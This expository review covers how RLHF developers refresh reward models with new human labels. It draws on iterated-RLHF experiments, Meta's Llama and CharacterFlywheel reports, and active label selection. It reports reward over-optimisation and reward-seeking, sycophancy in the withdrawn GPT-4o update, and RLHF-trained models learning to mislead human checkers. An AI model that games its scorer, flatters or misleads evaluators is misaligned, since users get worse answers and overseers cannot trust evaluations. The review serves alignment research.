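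Learned scorers could encourage reward-seeking more than checkable rewards do. When a correct test grades a program, a model gains little from thinking about the grader instead of the problem. But a reward model that gives higher scores to lists or agreement does so across many kinds of request, so a policy that worked this out could exploit it almost everywhere. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations. They also cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on documents about which behaviours reward models score highly went on to show those behaviours.

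If a reward model consistently rewards the same surface features, a policy can learn to write longer or more flattering answers by habit, without ever thinking about the reward model. A strong KL penalty also makes it harder for a rare line of reasoning to become common. Padding, flattery and errors that convince a judge are therefore not evidence of reward-seeking on their own. Researchers could test for reward-seeking by giving two copies of the policy opposite beliefs about which answer length the reward model prefers, and checking whether the length of their answers changes to match.

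## What fresh human labels repair, and how many are needed

Fresh labels compare answers that the policy writes now instead of ones it used to write, so they also test the scorer on habits that the policy learned by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

Suppose a policy has learned to end its summaries with "Any advice is welcome" because the reward model overrates that ending. A comparison can correct the mistake only if just one of its two summaries has the ending, because anything they share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share $q$ of the summaries have the ending, $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs are useful. If the starting model used the ending 1% of the time, 10,000 old labels include about 200 useful ones. Once the policy uses it half the time, 1,000 fresh labels include about 500 useful ones.

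Fresh labels lose this advantage if they are collected too late. When 99% of the policy's summaries have the ending, only about 20 of 1,000 fresh labels are useful. Labellers would then have to compare the policy's summaries with those of an older or different model.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a theoretical error bound that separates two effects of human labels. More labels improve the reward model's fit to the kind of answers it was trained on, while labelling answers closer to the current policy's reduces the mismatch between the training answers and those the reward model has to score. The bound does not specify how many labels to collect.

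### Four rounds of new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests what repeated labelling repairs. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole RLHF cycle, each time with new labels on the current policy's answers.

The researchers ran four rounds. In each, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and compared two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps on unlabelled prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran nearly all the set-ups from eight random starting points.

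In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. With the better set-ups, the fourth-round policy kept a positive gold score even at large distances, and the reward model's scores followed the gold scores much more closely. Some over-optimisation remained in every set-up, and most set-ups gained little after the third round.

The first reward model was probably weak, because it was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A developer who starts with a well-trained scorer may gain less from each new round of human labels.

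Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; average or lowest score from all rounds' models; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70M models; combining scores helped more with 160M |
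| Starting policy | Original model; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies; latest policy | The original model worked best |

A reward model trained only on the latest round's 1,000 labels led to a much better policy than the first round's reward model, which had the same number of labels. The gain therefore came partly from labelling current answers. Pooling the labels from all rounds also beat taking a fixed-size sample of them, so the number of labels mattered too. No option used 4,000 labels on the starting model's answers, so it is hard to say how much of the pooled result depends on the labels being fresh.

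New labels did not fix a policy that had already learned to exploit an old reward model. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had lost variety, so the improved reward model had few distinct answers to compare. Blended policies improved steadily but still scored below those restarted from the original model. However, a restarted policy has to relearn whatever it had gained.

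### How developers refresh their scorers

Meta's published reports give the most detail on how often a developer collects new labels. For Llama 2, Meta collected human comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The reward models were still improving when Meta added the last of the data.

As the policy improved, labellers more often saw little difference between two answers. According to *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they considered one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

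Refreshing the policy's training data also caused some forgetting. The third version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human labels and harder prompts as the model improved. Labellers compared answers from two different models, which helps when one model has a habit that appears in nearly all its answers. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It also discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was only slightly better.

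A more recent report shows how quickly a reward model can become outdated. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models on all labels up to a given date, then tested them on batches of labels from four dates in 2024. The table gives accuracy on recorded conversations, in per cent:

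| Latest labels in training | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model lost 15 points of accuracy on a batch dated less than a month later. On conversations between labellers and the characters, it was right on 50% to 51% of pairs from later batches, no better than guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data restored accuracy without making the reward model noticeably worse on older batches.

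The policy, users' conversations and the set of models that supplied the answers all changed between batches. The table therefore shows how quickly labels go out of date in a live product, but not how much of this is due to the policy exploiting its scorer.

Prompts also become outdated. In a live test, Nie and colleagues compared two policies trained from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters. Conversation prompts contain the model's earlier replies, which may be why old prompts are a poor match for a new policy.

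Frequent refreshes did not prevent over-optimisation within a round. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, while one trained on internal test conversations preferred it on only 43.7%. Emoji use had also jumped. After release, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta then capped such win rates at 65%, with a target of 60%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. One failure in eight releases is little evidence for an exact limit, but disagreement between scorers trained on different data is a useful warning of over-optimisation.

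OpenAI still has people rate answers from its current models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers, checking for flattery among other things. The documents behind the report mention projects with more than ten thousand contractors.

### How many labels it takes

Detecting that a scorer is outdated takes far fewer labels than retraining it. With 100 fresh comparisons, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a fall from 72.5% to 57.2%. Detecting a fall of 2 points would take about 2,500 comparisons.

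When two answers are close in quality, it takes more labels to establish which one people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a developer needs about 65 independent labels for the majority to favour that answer 95% of the time. If 55% prefer it, the developer needs about 270. A reward model needs far fewer labels per pair because it can learn from similar pairs, but labels still become less useful as a policy's answers converge in quality.

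Nie and colleagues tested whether collecting several labels per pair is worth the cost. They had three people judge each pair, then trained one reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair and another only on pairs where all three people agreed. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was 71.0% accurate and the second 70.9%, so paying for three labels per pair did not improve the reward model on this test.

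It did help in testing. The reward model's accuracy before this training was 66.8% on unanimous pairs and 59.0% on randomly chosen labels. Training on single labels raised the first figure by 4 points and the second by only 1. If a label matches the majority view with probability $q$, a scorer with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q),$$

assuming that the labeller's and scorer's errors are independent. Any real improvement therefore shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$. With $q = 0.75$, a 4-point gain looks like 2. Developers can save money by collecting single labels for training and repeated ones for a smaller test set, though Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training.

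### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Another way to save labels is to let a language model label the easy pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find the remaining ones as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair, following the user's instructions.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores the same pairs.
3. For each pair, the method subtracts the score of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner.
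4. A large positive difference means that the reward model agrees with the label, so the pair can stay as it is. A strongly negative difference suggests a wrong label, which the method reverses automatically.
5. People label pairs just above the strongly negative group, and the reward model trains again on the corrected data.

On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, this approach matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on data labelled entirely by humans, which Xu and colleagues attribute to careful data selection.

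The saving in human labels depends on the reward model being able to recognise the language model's mistakes. If both models prefer padded answers, that preference would go uncorrected, as it does with a confidence filter. People check fewer than 0.1% of the data from the confident group, and only to see whether overall agreement is low, so they could easily miss the problem.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and automatic labels on a much larger scale, with a final training set of 26 million pairs. Its smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% on a test of picking the best of several answers, compared with 61.5% for an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. Human-verified labels can evidently guide the selection of a great deal of other data. But the newer models also trained on far more pairs, so the comparison does not show how many human labels were needed.

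### Choosing comparisons during training

The original RLHF method already asked people about uncertain cases. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), that method trained several reward models and chose the comparisons on which the models disagreed most.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested a modern version at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labellers. The offline baseline used only labels for the starting model's answers. A second method updated the policy after every 25,600 comparisons and collected labels for its new answers. Two online methods updated both the policy and the reward model used to train it after every 64 comparisons,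 and one also chose which answers to compare.

To choose a pair, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. A set of 100 small scoring networks, all attached to the same language model, predicts the winner of each possible pair. The method then asks about the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_z(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_z$ is the prediction of network $z$. Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% make a pair worth labelling. If every network predicts 50%, they agree that the pair is a close call, and a label would teach them little. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The answers "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" formed the least informative pair, while "positive" and "Neutral" formed the most informative.

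Earlier online methods often collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the reward for every answer. The online methods and the periodic one all did much better than the offline baseline. When trained on pairs chosen for labelling, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000.

The paper also predicts that one million labels would match a billion offline ones. That prediction extends fitted curves far beyond the data, so the tenfold reduction in labels is the more reliable result, though it too may shrink with real people. Collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 takes about 310 updates, each of which has to wait for new judgments. Real people also get tired and change their preferences, while the simulator's preferences were fixed. The same simulator supplied the labels and graded the final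 policies, so the experiment shows how fast a policy can learn one fixed set of preferences.

As with other ensembles built on one language model, disagreement among the scoring networks cannot reveal errors they all share. Including some randomly chosen pairs from the current policy would use more labels but give people a chance to find these errors.

### Reusing human critiques

A preference label applies only to the two answers that a person compared. A written critique can be more reusable when the model being trained is itself a judge. Wang and colleagues give a judge a bonus for matching human critiques, and use a second scorer to predict that bonus where there are no human critiques. This scorer has to stay accurate as the judge's writing changes.

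At every step, the judge writes new critiques of pairs of answers that people have already critiqued. Another language model measures how well the judge's main points match those in the human critiques. The second scorer trains on these results, then scores critiques of other pairs. A human critique describes flaws in two fixed answers, so it remains valid however many new critiques the judge writes.

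This recalibration kept the second scorer accurate throughout training. A frozen version started out about as accurate but gradually became less so, and the judges trained with it performed worse. Using human critiques where they existed and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere worked less well than ignoring the critiques, perhaps because the two kinds of reward conflicted. Compared with rewarding only the verdict, the full method added 26% to the time per training step for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 32 billion.

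The judge was also more useful for training a policy. On Arena-Hard v2, a policy trained with it won 52% of comparisons and lost 39% against a policy trained with a judge that had learned only from verdicts, averaged over four AI evaluators.

All the critiques came from HelpSteer3, and no one wrote new ones during training. Recalibration therefore kept the second scorer up to date with the judge, but it didn't keep the judge up to date with any new policy. If a policy developed a habit not found in any HelpSteer3 answer, people would still need to look at its answers.

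### Where human labels fail as a standard

Updating a scorer with new labels helps only if they reflect what developers want. Honest disagreement among labellers is the mildest problem, because random inconsistency makes a preference look weaker but usually leaves the better answer ahead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that inconsistent labels are especially common in subjective tasks.

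Some labellers do not try to give their own judgment. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If 10% of labellers always chose the answer they considered worse, a preference shared by 75% of people would appear in 70% of the labels. The gap between the two answers' scores would fall from 1.10 to 0.85, but the preferred answer would still score higher.

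Labels copied from an AI system can do more systematic damage. Cox reports that companies working for OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. Such labels are recorded as human but may contain the same preference for length or polish that human labels are supposed to correct. Reviewers have trouble catching them because their instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable and tell them to look for patterns such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Cox doesn't estimate how many labels were affected.

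Even sincere judgments can reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the answers were too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings were fresh human judgments of real conversations, but they measured whether users liked an answer at that moment. Tests with users had looked good before release, although some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off.

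Labellers for Meta's characters chose the more engaging answer, and the company judged each version by how much people used it. Fresh labels kept the reward model accurate by that standard, but people do not necessarily benefit from using the characters more.

People can be fooled in the same way as automatic judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems, though the policy had not improved at either task. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would teach a reward model to repeat these mistakes. People would need reference answers, more time or tools such as program tests, which would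 make each label more expensive.

Finally, preferences may change. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, partly because researchers can collect new votes when models or preferences change. A style that seems friendly at first can become irritating once every answer has it. Meta found this with emojis and reduced them by adjusting its labelling guidelines and training data.

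Changing preferences complicate the advice to pool labels from every round. The labels from Wolf and colleagues' gold model reflected the same preferences throughout, so a change in preferences never made an old label out of date. At Meta, reward models trained on newer data remained accurate on older batches, so preferences probably did not reverse much in those three months. They might over several years, and a developer would then need people to judge some of the old pairs again to find out which labels to keep.
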